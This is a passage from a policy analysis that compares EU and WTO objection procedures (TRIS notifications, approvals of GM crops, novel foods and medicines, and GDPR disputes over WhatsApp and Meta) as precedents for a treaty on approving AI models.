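The closest precedent is Antigua and Barbuda's 2003 complaint that American laws kept its online casinos out of the US market. The United States had opened its market for recreational services, apparently without thinking of casinos, and the Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that a ban on remote gambling was in effect a quota of zero. It accepted that the laws protected public morals, but the United States still lost because it could not show that it applied them equally to American companies taking bets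 on horse races. The United States never fully complied, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to 21 million dollars a year.

The services agreement also has exceptions for privacy, public order, health and national security. Italy's order against DeepSeek would probably survive a complaint, because it enforced a privacy law that applies to companies from every country. A ban on all models from one country would need the security exception, and other governments would object. *WTO: China slams EU's revised Cybersecurity Act* (Kanth, 2026) reports that at a WTO meeting in June 2026, China criticised an EU plan to exclude "high-risk suppliers" from 18 sectors. China called the plan disguised protectionism and asked the EU to delete or rewrite the categories. Members also discussed India's measures on mobile apps at the meeting.

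A country that blocks a dangerous model will therefore probably face a few years of hostile statements in Geneva, and retaliation at worst. The EU can easily withstand that. Indonesia or Malaysia might be more hesitant, particularly if the developer's home country is also a major export market for them.

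## What happens when a notification delays a national law?

A government that ignores the WTO's notice rules risks complaints from other members and perhaps, years later, a panel ruling. An EU government that fails to notify other EU countries risks more, because its own courts must refuse to apply the law. Officials call the EU procedure TRIS, after the Technical Regulation Information System, the public database that holds the drafts.

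### Which drafts have to wait, and for how long

*Directive (EU) 2015/1535* (European Parliament and Council, 2015) requires governments to notify the European Commission of draft requirements for products, including their composition, testing and labelling, and of draft rules aimed specifically at online services. It also covers bans and some voluntary agreements and codes of practice that firms effectively have to follow, but not rules that affect online services only incidentally.

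The government has to send the draft to the Commission while it can still make substantial changes. The Commission passes it to the other member states, and anyone can comment through the TRIS website. The procedure also covers documents other than statutes. For example, on 31 March 2026 Italy notified the *Guidelines for the adoption of Artificial Intelligence in public administration* (2026), which AgID, its digital agency, had written for public offices.

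The three-month standstill starts when the Commission receives the draft. During that time, the Commission and other member states can send comments. The government must take these into account "as far as possible", but they don't extend the standstill. A detailed opinion does, and it also requires the government to report what it proposes to do about the objection.

| What happens in the first three months | Total wait for a product rule | Total wait for a rule on online services |
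|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or comments only | 3 months | 3 months |
| A detailed opinion | 6 months | 4 months |
| The Commission announces that it will propose EU legislation | 12 months | No extension |
| The Commission finds that an existing EU proposal covers the subject | 12 months | 12 months |

A 12-month wait becomes 18 months if the Council, where national ministers vote, adopts its first position on the EU legislation in that time. A rule on chatbots would normally fall in the right-hand column, so an objection from another country would delay it by only one month.

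The urgency exception covers serious and unforeseeable circumstances that threaten public health or safety and leave no time for consultation. For online services, a government can also cite public policy, particularly the protection of minors. The government must still notify the Commission of the rule and explain the urgency, and the Commission gives its view of the explanation.

### Laws that courts must refuse to apply

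The directive contains no penalty for failing to notify, but the EU's Court of Justice created one in 1996. CIA Security, a Belgian company, was selling a burglar alarm without the approval that Belgian rules required, and two competitors asked a court in Liège to stop it from trading. Belgium had never notified those rules. The Court of Justice held that national courts must refuse to apply a technical regulation that the government has failed to notify, and that a company can rely on this even in a dispute with another company.

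The Court went further in *Unilever Italia* in 2000. Italy had notified a draft law on the labelling of olive oil's origin, and the Commission had answered that it planned EU legislation, which required Italy to wait 12 months. Italy passed the law within a few months anyway. Unilever then delivered olive oil to Central Food, which refused to pay because the labels didn't comply with the new law. The Court held that the Italian judge had to disregard a law adopted during the standstill, so Central Food couldn't use it to avoid paying.

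A firm sued under such a law can therefore defend itself by showing that the rule needed notification and that the government either didn't notify it or didn't wait the required time before adopting it. The firm doesn't have to prove that the rule is unnecessary or bad for trade. Google used this defence when VG Media, a German collecting society, relied on a 2013 law to seek payment for press excerpts in search results. Germany hadn't notified the law, and in 2019 the Court of Justice held that it couldn't be applied against Google.

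This is hard on people who rely on published laws. Central Food had only insisted on labels that Italian law required. Francis Jacobs, the advocate general who advised the Court in the case, opposed the result partly because traders would no longer know which laws governed their contracts. The penalty did get governments' attention, though. After the alarm judgment, the Dutch government searched its legislation and found several hundred rules it had failed to notify.

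A driver named Lemmens, prosecuted for drink-driving, argued that his breath test was inadmissible because the rule on breath-testing devices had not been notified. The EU Court of Justice disagreed in 1998. An un-notified rule is unenforceable where it hinders the sale or use of a product, and using a breath test as evidence against a driver hinders neither. Rules outside the notification directive can be enforced without notification. Uber's defence failed in 2018 because the Court regarded its service in France as transport, which the directive doesn't cover, so France had not needed to notify its criminal law on unlicensed rides.

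The procedure's most important limit is that a government can notify, wait and then reject the objection. Because it has followed the procedure, its law is enforceable unless a court finds that the content breaches EU law. The Commission can bring infringement proceedings, but these take years. Other countries can therefore use a detailed opinion to delay a law and argue against it, but not to veto it.

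The penalty for failing to notify works largely because someone has a reason to look for the missing notification. CIA Security, Unilever and Google all stood to gain if a court refused to apply the national rule. A treaty could similarly invalidate a country's approval of an AI model if the country hadn't notified its partners, but the developer would have little reason to tell a judge about the omission. So a competitor, an injured person or a foreign government would need the right to bring the case.

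### How often anyone objects

Few drafts receive a formal objection. The figures below come from two European Commission sources, *Operation of the single market transparency directive from 2016 to 2020* (2022) and *Notifications in the field of technical regulations (TRIS) and services (IMI)*. The second includes notifications from a few neighbouring countries that take part.

| | 2016–2020 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
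|---|---|---|
| Drafts notified | 3,553 | 787 |
| Detailed opinions from the Commission | 212 | 40 |
| Detailed opinions from member states | 243 | 43 |
| Comments from the Commission | 816 | 59 |
| Comments from member states | 475 | 70 |

In the later period, the Commission sent detailed opinions on about 5 percent of drafts. Adding those from member states raises the share to at most 11 percent, and probably less, because several governments can object to the same draft. That is still far above the WTO's rate of one committee concern per 70 notifications. A detailed opinion automatically delays the draft, which may make writing one more worthwhile.

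Member states sent slightly more than half of the detailed opinions in both periods, and the Commission sent the rest. Only the Commission can impose the 12-month wait, and it did so five times between 2016 and 2020, for drafts on subjects such as organic rabbit meat and disposable plastics.

It is harder to establish how many drafts governments change after an objection. Governments withdrew 29 of the 787 drafts in the later period, presumably some for unrelated reasons. An earlier Commission report, summarised by the European Parliament, found that governments had replied to 79 percent of the Commission's detailed opinions, but a reply can be a refusal. By the end of the later period, the Commission had the final text for only 30 percent of the notified drafts. Some of the others were still going through parliament. Without the final text, nobody can check whether a government changed its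 draft after an objection.

The Commission's examples are more encouraging, though it naturally chose ones that make the procedure look good. Italy drafted a decree requiring drivers with small children to install an alarm that warns them if they leave a child in the car. The alarm had to message or call at least three phone numbers, and devices from other EU countries had to go through an approval procedure in Italy. The Commission objected that Italy hadn't shown these requirements to be proportionate, and Italy rewrote the decree while keeping its safety aim. Several countries also changed or withdrew draft rules on drones because EU rules were on the way.

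### Italy's AI law

Italy notified its AI bill on 2 August 2024, the day after the EU's AI Act came into force. The Commission sent a detailed opinion on 4 November, the first working day after the three months ended, and warned that Italy could face infringement proceedings if it ignored the objections.

Accounts of the opinion differ. Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”*, relied on a parliamentary record showing that the opinion concerned two provisions. One told public bodies to favour AI suppliers that kept "critical" data in Italian data centres. The other required an "AI" label at the beginning and end of any AI-made programme, including streamed video. The AI Act already requires companies to disclose AI-made content, but in more general terms. Hogan Lovells' *AI Legislation* lists many more objections. Both accounts may be right if the Commission formally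 objected to the two technical rules and made recommendations on the rest.

The Senate passed an amended bill in March 2025, and the law took effect on 10 October. Most of the changes listed in the table below come from Agrati's (2025) study of the bill's passage through parliament, *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*.

| The notified bill | The Commission's concern | The final law |
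|---|---|---|
| Preference for AI suppliers that keep "critical" data in Italian data centres | Vague term, and bias towards Italian sites | Kept, but optional and for "strategic" data |
| "AI" labels on AI-made programmes | Overlap with the AI Act, and stricter duties | Deleted |
| Its own definition of an AI model | Conflict with the AI Act | Replaced by a reference to the AI Act |
| Duty to tell patients about the benefits and reasoning of medical AI | More than the AI Act requires | Reduced to a right to know that AI is in use |
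| Limits on AI in professions such as law | Restrictions on AI that isn't high-risk | Softer wording |
| Government agencies as AI supervisors | Too little independence | Kept |

The standstill did not delay the law, because even with the extension it ended around the beginning of December 2024, and the Senate didn't vote until March 2025. The Commission's arguments and its threat to sue had more effect than the wait. Agrati calls the removal of the labelling article the Senate's most significant change. It is also the clearest success for the opinion, since EU countries may not restate or tighten EU regulations that already apply directly.

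The Commission wasn't responsible for all the changes, because members of parliament were also proposing their own. The Italian Parliament's *Legge 23 settembre 2025* (2025) requires officials and judges to interpret it in line with the AI Act, and the commentary *Principi e finalità della legge italiana* traces that wording to a parliamentary amendment. *Italy's AI Law* by Baker Botts, however, credits the Commission's scrutiny for a framework that forbids obligations beyond those in EU law. Some senators also proposed extending the data-centre preference to sites anywhere in the EU, which would have answered the main objection, but the final law still favours sites in Italy.

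Nearly every change made the law less strict. The Commission's criticism of the supervisors was the only objection that asked for stronger oversight, and it was among those Italy rejected. Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* reports that Italy still gave the job to two government agencies, one for digital services and one for cybersecurity. One case can't show whether countries typically reject such objections. The government has since given preliminary approval, on 10 June 2026, to draft decrees that fill in the details, according to Jones Day's *Italy’s AI Compliance Push Enters A New Phase* (2026).

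A second Italian case shows how little the procedure constrains a government after an objection. Italy notified a draft rule on online services on 16 October 2024, according to the European Commission's message log. The Commission asked for more information twelve days later and sent a detailed opinion on 15 January 2025, one day before the initial three-month standstill ended. Italy answered on 24 February, about a week after the extended standstill had expired. The directive sets no deadline for such an answer, so Italy could have adopted the rule before answering. The Commission acknowledged receiving the adopted text on 21 October 2025.

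### Ways around the wait

The simplest way for a government to avoid the wait is not to notify the draft. In 2017, 2018 and 2019, almost every member state failed to notify some drafts, or to notify them again after changing them. The Commission found that most countries missed ten or fewer a year. If all 28 members missed ten, the total would be 280 a year, compared with the roughly 670 drafts that governments did notify.

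A government can also notify a rule and then adopt it too early, as Italy did with olive oil. On 7 July 2023, before the Commission had answered its notification, France enacted a law requiring social networks to obtain a parent's consent for users under 15. But the French parliament had made the law's start depend on the Commission's confirmation that it complied with EU law. The confirmation didn't come, and by 2025 the law had still not taken effect. The risk that courts would ignore the law may have made France more careful than Italy had been.

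Claims of urgency are harder to police, because the Commission receives only a short letter whether the emergency is real or invented. In 2020 governments notified about 150 COVID-19 measures only after adopting them, including some that restricted the movement of masks and medicines. The Commission accepted the late notices because other countries could at least see what their neighbours had done, and it helped governments correct measures that blocked essential goods. A government that claims urgency without good reason has adopted its rule during the standstill, and the olive oil judgment suggests that courts should then disregard the rule.

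The last method is to notify a mild draft and tighten it afterwards. The directive requires a new notification, and so a new standstill, if changes significantly alter the draft's scope, add requirements, make them more restrictive or bring the start date forward. The Court enforced this in 2014 in a case about farmers prosecuted under Swedish rules on cages for laying hens. It held that if Sweden had shortened the timetable significantly without notifying the Commission again, the new date couldn't bind the farmers. A government that only loosens its draft usually doesn't have to notify it again. A procedure for approving AI models would have to do the reverse and require a new notification when safeguards are loosened, so that a developer couldn't notify a model with strong safeguards and then release it with weaker ones.

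When member states never send the Commission the final text of a law, changes made late in parliament are easy to miss. The Commission has called the low number of final texts it receives a problem that member states must address. On 29 April 2026 it also published guidance on the duty to notify, which it announced in *Commission aims to tackle ‘Terrible Ten’ Single Market barriers* (2026).

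## What happened when EU countries could object to each other's product approvals?

EU law lets governments challenge each other's restrictions through a notification procedure, and has also let them challenge approvals of genetically modified (GM) crops, new foods and medicines. In each field, one country examined a product on behalf of the others, who could object before it reached their markets. Medicines regulators settled most of their formal disputes within 60 days. New foods took about three years or more on average. Spain began assessing one GM maize in 2001, and 16 years later EU countries still had not agreed on whether to allow farmers to grow it.

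### A maize that Spain found safe

Under Directive 2001/18, a company that wants to sell or grow a GM crop applies to one country's authority, which has 90 days to assess the risks to health and the environment. If the assessment is favourable, the other governments have 60 days to object, with reasons, and another 45 days to negotiate a settlement. If no objection remains, the first country gives consent that is valid throughout the EU. A single remaining objection moves the decision to EU level. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food, gives an opinion, the Commission drafts a decision, and representatives of the national governments vote on it.

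Governments objected to almost every application at the first stage, so the first country hardly ever had the final say. The few exceptions included carnations with an altered petal colour. Nobody seems to have published a full count of the first-stage objections.

Maize 1507, an insect-resistant variety, took the usual route. Pioneer, an American seed company, applied in Spain in 2001 for permission to grow it. Spain's assessment was favourable, other countries objected, and EFSA concluded in 2005 that the maize was as safe as conventional maize. The Commission then left the application undecided until Pioneer sued, and in September 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. Ministers considered the proposal to approve the maize in February 2014. Nineteen of the 28 countries opposed it, according to a Reuters report excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project,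 but that wasn't enough to reject it under the EU's weighted voting.

A vote in March 2017 also failed to produce a decision, as Food Ingredients First's *Member States GM Crop Vote But There's No Qualified Majority* (2017) reported. The Commission could then have approved the maize on its own, but it didn't. Eriksson, Sagi and colleagues (2019) wrote that an older maize, MON810, was still the only GM crop farmers could legally grow in the EU, and named the regulatory gridlock as one of the main reasons.

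### The halt of 1998 to 2004

In an early case in January 1997, the Commission approved an insect-resistant maize that France had assessed, despite other governments' objections. France was almost alone in supporting the approval, and Austria and Luxembourg banned the maize within weeks.

The EU approved no GM crops between late 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products. They held 30 of the 87 votes at the time, and 26 were enough to prevent the qualified majority that the EU requires for such decisions.

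The halt began when the Commission stopped pushing applications through, although no law required this and the Commission could have kept approving crops without a majority, as it had in 1997. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003, and in 2006 a panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed its approvals. By then approvals had resumed under new labelling rules and a second approval law, Regulation 1829/2003. Under that law EFSA handles the risk assessment and governments always vote, whether or not anyone has objected.

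The WTO case matters for any procedure that lets states challenge permissive decisions. If objections keep a foreign product off the market for years, the exporting country can challenge the delay as a trade restriction.

### Votes that decided nothing

*EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2015) covers votes held between December 2003 and early 2015 on 50 GM crops that had each received a favourable opinion from EFSA. Governments voted 61 times in a committee of national experts and 57 times at the next level, first among ministers and later in an appeal committee. They reached a qualified majority once in the lower committee and never at the higher level.

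Approving or rejecting a draft takes a qualified majority, which since November 2014 has meant at least 55 percent of the countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. If a vote on a crop produces neither majority, the decision goes back to the Commission. On 24 October 2014, under the older system, an oilseed rape from the American company Monsanto received 140 of the 260 votes it needed. If France, Germany, Italy and Poland had also voted yes, it would still have been six votes short.

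Abstentions made a majority harder to reach. France, Italy, Bulgaria and Ireland abstained in at least 40 percent of the lower committee's votes. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against in a count of support for a crop, but a minister can describe it at home as neutrality.

Smart and colleagues also tested what predicts a vote in favour. At the higher level, a model that used only the voting country's identity scored 0.44 on a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1. Adding the year, crop type, new trait, intended use and developer's home region raised the score only to 0.47. Austria voted against every crop, and the Netherlands supported every crop at the higher level. Governments were evidently voting on GM crops in general, so better evidence about a particular crop would have changed few votes. Support grew slightly over the years.

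Mühlböck and Tosun (2017), in *How EU member states have tried and failed to reach agreement*, examined why governments took these positions. Ministers were less likely to support a crop if their public worried more about GM products, and their party's ideology and the interests of their country's farmers also mattered. Mühlböck and Tosun consider the resulting approvals democratically weak because the Commission can approve a crop without majority support unless enough governments oppose it.

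The deadlock lasted well beyond 2015. According to *Thirty six objections and counting*, by the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, the Parliament passed 36 objections to draft GM approvals after December 2015, nearly all for imports. In 34 of those cases governments had failed to reach a qualified majority in favour, and the other two were awaiting a final vote. The Parliament's objections aren't binding. In February 2017 the Commission proposed new voting rules, partly to make governments share responsibility for such decisions, but the proposal stalled.

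Deadlock hurt companies that wanted to grow GM crops in the EU much more than those that wanted to import them. The Commission approved imports without a majority, and by 2015 the EU had authorised 61 GM crops for import and processing but only one for cultivation. The United States had authorised 115 for cultivation. Companies eventually stopped applying to grow new crops in the EU, so the record of failed votes understates what the objections prevented.

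### National bans and the opt-out

A country whose objection to a crop failed could still ban it temporarily under EU law if new evidence gave its government reason to think the crop was dangerous. The Commission then had to propose either accepting the ban or lifting it. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary and Luxembourg used this power, and EFSA generally found that their evidence did not justify a ban.

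When the Commission tried to lift eight of these bans in June 2005, ministers rejected its proposals by a qualified majority. In March 2009 they also upheld the Austrian and Hungarian bans on growing MON810. So governments that could never reach a qualified majority for or against a crop could reach one to defend another country's right to refuse it.

In 2015, EU Directive 2015/412 made this a general rule. A country can now keep an approved crop from being grown on its territory for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, without showing that the crop is unsafe. The Commission hoped that countries which could opt out would stop blocking approvals for everyone else. Smart and colleagues doubted it at the time, because that would have required at least two of France, Germany and Italy to change sides.

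By January 2017, 19 countries had opted out of growing three GM maizes in all or part of their territory, according to CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* (2017), but the committee voting on the maizes still reached no majority on any of them. European Biotechnology's *EU nations go on blocking GM crops* describes the March 2017 vote as a failed first test of the opt-out. Governments that had opted out were still unwilling to vote to allow the crops in other countries, presumably because their voters would have seen it as support for GM farming.

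The opt-out let most governments get what they wanted at home. It works because maize mostly stays where farmers plant it. AI models don't stay in one place, so a similar opt-out would protect a country much less.

### Novel foods

In EU law, a novel food is one that people in the EU did not eat to any significant degree before 15 May 1997, such as krill oil and some insects. From 1997 to 2017, a company applied under Regulation 258/97 to the country where it first wanted to sell the food. That country's food agency had three months to write an assessment, and the other EU countries then had 60 days to object. An objection had to give reasons, but it could concern labelling as well as safety, and the regulation set no minimum level of risk for objecting. If anyone objected, the company had to wait for an EU decision.

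People in Central America had eaten chia seeds for centuries when a company applied through Britain in 2003 to sell them in the EU. Other EU countries objected after the British assessment, and EFSA also examined the seeds. The EU approved them in October 2009 for use in bread, at up to 5 percent.

Other foods had similar delays. Food Manufacture's *Novel food rules killing business* (2007) reported that a consultant working for the European food industry put the average wait at 35 months, with some companies waiting five years. *The effect of the EU's novel food regulations on firm investment decisions* (Varacca, Soregaroli and colleagues, 2024) cites later studies with averages of 3.3 and 3.8 years. In the study with the 3.3-year average, individual cases ranged from about eight months to almost ten years.

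Objections caused much of the delay because they often made EFSA repeat an assessment that a national agency had already done. EFSA had no deadline for the second assessment. Sending the file to EFSA was the safest choice for an agency with doubts, because the delay did not hurt the agency and nobody would have blamed it if a food reached the market two years late.

The EU replaced this system with Regulation 2015/2283, which has applied since January 2018. Companies now apply to the Commission, and EFSA does the only safety assessment, normally within nine months. The Commission then has seven months to draft a decision, and governments still vote on it. Governments can also still object under a simplified route for foods with at least 25 years of safe use outside the EU. They and EFSA have four months to raise safety objections, and the Commission approves the food if nobody does.

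Varacca and colleagues analysed 326 applications, split almost evenly between the old and new systems, and found that the new one had not made approval faster. This doesn't support the claim in the Finnish Food Authority's *Novel food regulation* that the new time limits have shortened the process. The share of applications decided within a year fell after 2018, and the odds of approval roughly halved, though many newer applications were still pending when the data ended. A report cited by NutraIngredients' *Supplements 101 navigating novel food legislation* (2025) put the average wait at more than two and a half years.

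National objections therefore can't have been the only cause of the delays. *EU novel food delays*, a guest article in AgFunderNews, attributes delays to EFSA's repeated requests for data. Applicants receive 2.7 extra requests on average and take about 130 days to answer each, which accounts for almost half of EFSA's evaluation time. Objections under the old system may often have exposed weak applications that would have been delayed anyway.

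### Medicines

The EU licenses some medicines centrally, including new treatments for cancer and HIV. Companies sell most others, especially generics (copies of existing drugs), under national licences. Directive 2001/83 governs how one country's assessment applies elsewhere. A lead authority writes the assessment, and regulators in the other countries where the company wants to sell the drug normally have 90 days to accept it.

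EU medicines regulators can refuse to accept another country's approval of a drug only because of a "potential serious risk to public health". The European Commission's *Guideline on the definition of a potential serious risk to public health* (2006) describes such refusals as exceptional. A regulator has to show a significant probability that the drug, used as proposed, will cause a serious hazard that affects public health. It must send detailed reasons to the lead authority, the other regulators and the company.

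The disagreement then goes to a coordination group of national regulators, who have 60 days to agree. If they can't, a scientific committee at the European Medicines Agency gives an opinion, and the Commission turns it into a decision that binds every country involved, including the lead authority's. An objection can therefore overturn a licence that another country has already granted. Regulators that accept the assessment may license the drug without waiting for the result, so the standstill applies mainly in the countries that object.

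*An analysis of marketing authorisation applications* (Ebbers, Langedijk and colleagues, 2015) covers all 10,392 procedures that ended between 2006 and 2013. Regulators referred 377 of them (3.6 percent) to the coordination group. The referral rate fell from 14.5 percent in 2006 to 1.6 percent in 2013.

The group settled 272 of the 377 cases, approving 239 drugs and rejecting 33. The other 105 went to the agency's committee, and 37 of those ended in refusal. Altogether, 70 applications failed after an objection, or 19 percent of the disputed cases and less than 1 percent of all procedures. The outcome depended heavily on what the regulators objected to.

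| Main objection | Disputed cases | Ended without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the clinical studies | 64 | 21, or 33 percent |
| Whether the drug is equivalent to an existing one | 64 | 21, or 33 percent |
| Balance of benefits and risks | 83 | 8, or 10 percent |
| Manufacturing quality or packaging | 38 | 3, or 8 percent |
| Wording and paperwork | 40 | 2, or 5 percent |
| Several of these | 88 | 15, or 17 percent |

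Nineteen of the cases about benefits and risks concerned safety alone, and all 19 drugs got licences. Objections succeeded most often when a regulator could point to a flaw in the company's studies, and usually failed when it simply judged the side effects more harshly than other regulators did.

Disputes were also more common when one country had already licensed the drug, arising in 8.6 percent of procedures, compared with 1.8 percent when all the countries considered it together before any had licensed it. Ebbers and colleagues suggest that a regulator is less willing to change a decision it has already made, and that companies withdraw more readily before they have a licence to lose. Complaints at the WTO about draft rules follow the same pattern.

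The low rate of disputes leaves out some conflict. In a survey of 208 procedures, answered by 16 of 58 companies, about 11 percent of the procedures had failed before anyone referred them. Companies also withdrew applications in individual countries where they expected trouble, or didn't apply there at all. Disputes may therefore have fallen after 2006 partly because companies learned which regulators to avoid, though regulators also gained experience and clearer guidance.

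Disputes now rarely reach the agency's committee. The European Medicines Agency (2026) lists only one for 2025, over a melatonin tablet called Melatomed. Germany requested the review, which started on 16 October, and the committee recommended a licence on 11 December. The Commission issued its binding decision on 18 February 2026.

### Why the medicines procedure works better

| | GM crops | Novel foods until 2017 | Medicines |
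|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for objecting | Risk to health or the environment | Any reasoned objection, including about labelling | Potential serious risk to public health |
| Frequency of objections | Almost every application | Routine, but without a published count | 3.6 percent of procedures |
| Who waits | The whole EU | The whole EU | Mainly the objecting countries |
| Typical result | Deadlock, then a decision by the Commission or none | EFSA repeats the assessment | Agreement among regulators within 60 days |

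Limiting objections to medicines to serious risks to public health probably helps less than it seems to. Thirty of the 377 disputes were about the wording of product information, which can rarely have posed such a risk. Regulators that raised these objections almost always lost, which gave them a reason to stop that the food agencies never had. Objections to GM crops also had to concern risks to health or the environment, but governments that opposed the technology easily phrased their opposition that way.

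Shared scientific standards explain more. Generics made up 78 percent of the medicines procedures, and regulators have an agreed test for them. The amount of drug that reaches the blood must match the original's within set limits, usually 80 to 125 percent. Regulators disputed about 3 percent of generics but more than 10 percent of applications with a full set of new studies. Novel foods had no comparable test, since a krill oil and a cricket powder raise different questions. Standards did little to settle disputes over GM crops, because governments kept voting against crops that EFSA had found safe.

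Giving one body the power to decide isn't enough on its own to settle objections either. The Commission could approve a GM crop after a deadlock, and did so for imports. It has the same formal role for medicines, where national representatives also vote on the Commission's draft decision if a case gets that far. Governments seldom fight the medicines agency's committee over a generic, so the Commission can follow the committee's opinion without political trouble. But following the European Food Safety Authority's opinion on growing GM maize 1507 would have meant overriding 19 governments.

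Political salience best explains what happened with crops. It fits the voting studies and explains why the Commission was willing to approve imported animal feed but not a crop grown in European fields. It can't explain the delays for foods, because few voters have strong opinions about krill oil and the delays continued after the EU abolished most national objections. The main problem with foods seems to have been uncertain evidence, made worse because countries lost nothing by objecting.

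The comparison is biased in favour of medicines, because the most novel drugs go through the central procedure from the start and companies can leave a hostile country out of an application. The 3.6 percent therefore comes mostly from products that regulators already understood, in countries that the company had chosen. A frontier model would be more like maize 1507, because it would attract public attention and governments might already have made up their minds. It would also be like a novel food, because testers have no agreed threshold for an acceptable result.

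## What happened when privacy regulators could overrule a lenient colleague?

Under the GDPR, one country also decides on behalf of others, but here regulators have used their objections to make a colleague's decision stricter. A company active in several EU countries normally answers to one lead authority, the regulator in the country of its main establishment. For Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The other regulators can object to Ireland's draft decision, and a vote among all the regulators can overrule it.

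### Four weeks to object

Article 60 of the GDPR requires the lead authority to investigate, share what it learns and send a draft decision to the other regulators concerned. These include any regulator that received a complaint or whose residents the case substantially affects. They have four weeks to object. If none objects, they count as agreeing and the decision binds them.

An objection must be "relevant and reasoned". The regulator raising it must dispute whether the company broke the law, or whether the planned action complies with it, and clearly show how serious a risk the draft decision poses to people's rights. A regulator can send comments instead, but they have no legal effect. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the other regulators have two weeks to respond.

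If the lead authority rejects an objection, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which consists of the heads of the national regulators and the EU's data protection supervisor. Article 65 gives the Board one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, and the chair can add a second month for a complex case. If the Board still hasn't decided, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority. The lead authority then has a month to issue a final decision that follows the Board's.

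The falling threshold helps prevent deadlock. Votes on GM crops failed for years because the required majority stayed the same however often governments missed it. A privacy dispute should end within about ten weeks of the Board accepting the file as complete. However, the GDPR sets no deadline for the first draft, or for referring a dispute after the objections arrive.

### WhatsApp's fine

On 10 December 2018 Ireland's privacy regulator began investigating whether WhatsApp had told people clearly enough what it did with their data, including what it shared with other Facebook companies. WhatsApp also collected non-users' phone numbers from its users' contact lists.

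Ireland circulated its draft on 24 December 2020. It had found several breaches and proposed a fine of 30 to 50 million euros, according to Mondaq (2021). WhatsApp had expected a larger fine. BNN Bloomberg's *WhatsApp in line for fine as data watchdogs resolve dispute* reported that the company had already set aside 77.5 million euros.

Eight regulators objected. GRC World Forums lists them as the German federal authority and those of Baden-Württemberg, France, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Portugal. They disputed which rules WhatsApp had broken, whether the scrambled phone numbers of non-users were still personal data, and whether the penalty was adequate. Ireland didn't accept the objections and referred the dispute on 3 June 2021.

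On 28 July the Board found further breaches, ruled that the scrambled numbers were personal data, and told Ireland to set a higher fine that took into account the whole Facebook group's sales and every breach, not only the gravest. It also cut WhatsApp's deadline to comply from the six months Ireland had proposed to three. The final fine was 225 million euros, at least four and a half times what Ireland had proposed.

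### Meta's data transfers

The second case concerned Facebook's transfer of European users' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it and Europeans had little legal remedy. In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the main legal arrangement for such transfers, and Ireland opened an inquiry in August.

Ireland's draft of 6 July 2022 was strict in finding the transfers illegal and ordering Meta to suspend them, but it contained no fine (EDPB, *Binding Decision 1/2023 on the dispute submitted by the Irish SA*, 2023). Ireland argued that a fine would add nothing to the suspension's deterrent effect and would be disproportionate because Meta had acted in good faith while the law was unsettled.

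Austria, France, Germany and Spain objected. They agreed with the findings and the suspension, but wanted a fine for what Meta had already done. Austria warned that without a fine, other companies would conclude that breaking the rules was cheaper than obeying them. France and Germany also pointed out that Ireland had not ordered anything about the data already stored in the United States. Ireland didn't regard Spain's objection as relevant and reasoned, but the Board accepted all four. Six other regulators had sent only comments, which the Board did not consider.

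On 13 April 2023 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) instructed Ireland to fine Meta, starting the calculation at between 20 and 100 percent of the legal maximum. Ireland also had to order Meta to stop, within six months, unlawfully storing or otherwise processing the data already in the United States. The fine was 1.2 billion euros, which the EDPB's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023) called the largest ever under the GDPR.

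The order to stop sending data to the United States had less effect than the fine. Ireland gave Meta five months to suspend new transfers, according to its statement reprinted in *Meta fined record $1.3 billion for violating EU privacy rules*. In July 2023, before the deadline, the European Commission approved a new arrangement for these transfers, and Facebook never had to stop.

Both cases took about two years and nine months, and in both the investigation took up most of that time.

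| Stage | WhatsApp | Meta's data transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the inquiry to the draft | 24 months | 22 months |
| Draft to referral | 5 months | 6 months |
| Referral to the Board's decision | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Board's decision to announcement of the fine | 5 weeks | 6 weeks |

The vote was quick, and the objections added less than a year in each case. Even that delay would be too long for an AI model already in use, unless a standstill applied. The GDPR holds up the draft decision while regulators argue, but it doesn't stop the company, so WhatsApp and Facebook kept operating.

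### Ten disputes in eight years

Regulators rarely take a dispute as far as the Board. In its annual report for 2025, the EDPB (2026) counted 414 new cross-border cases and 572 final decisions under the lead-authority system, and the Board had to settle none of them. It settled none in 2024 either, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. Between May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, and July 2026, the Board decided ten disputes and ruled on two urgent requests. Ireland was the lead authority in eight of the ten disputes, and France and Belgium in one each.

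The Board sees the two quiet years as a sign of growing consensus. That is partly convincing, because Ireland's drafts have become tougher. In 2025 it proposed to fine TikTok 530 million euros, mostly for sending European users' data to China, and no other regulator objected. Three years earlier it had argued against fining Meta for its transfers. A regulator that expects its colleagues to overrule it has good reason to write a draft they will accept, so the votes of 2021 to 2023 probably influenced many later decisions that never reached a vote.

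The figure of 572 is less impressive than it looks, though. Many of these decisions settle one person's complaint, such as one about a company that failed to delete an account, and few regulators would dispute those. The count also leaves out every case in which the lead authority hasn't finished a draft.

### Lawsuits against the Board

Ireland's regulator went to court over the limits of the Board's power. In 2018, people in Austria, Belgium and Germany complained about how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used their data, particularly for advertising. When the Board decided the resulting disputes in December 2022, it told Ireland to change its findings and to investigate matters the drafts had left out, such as whether Meta used sensitive data about people's health or beliefs. Ireland accepted the changes but sued over the order to investigate. It argued that the Board could settle disputes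 about a draft but couldn't direct an independent regulator's investigations.

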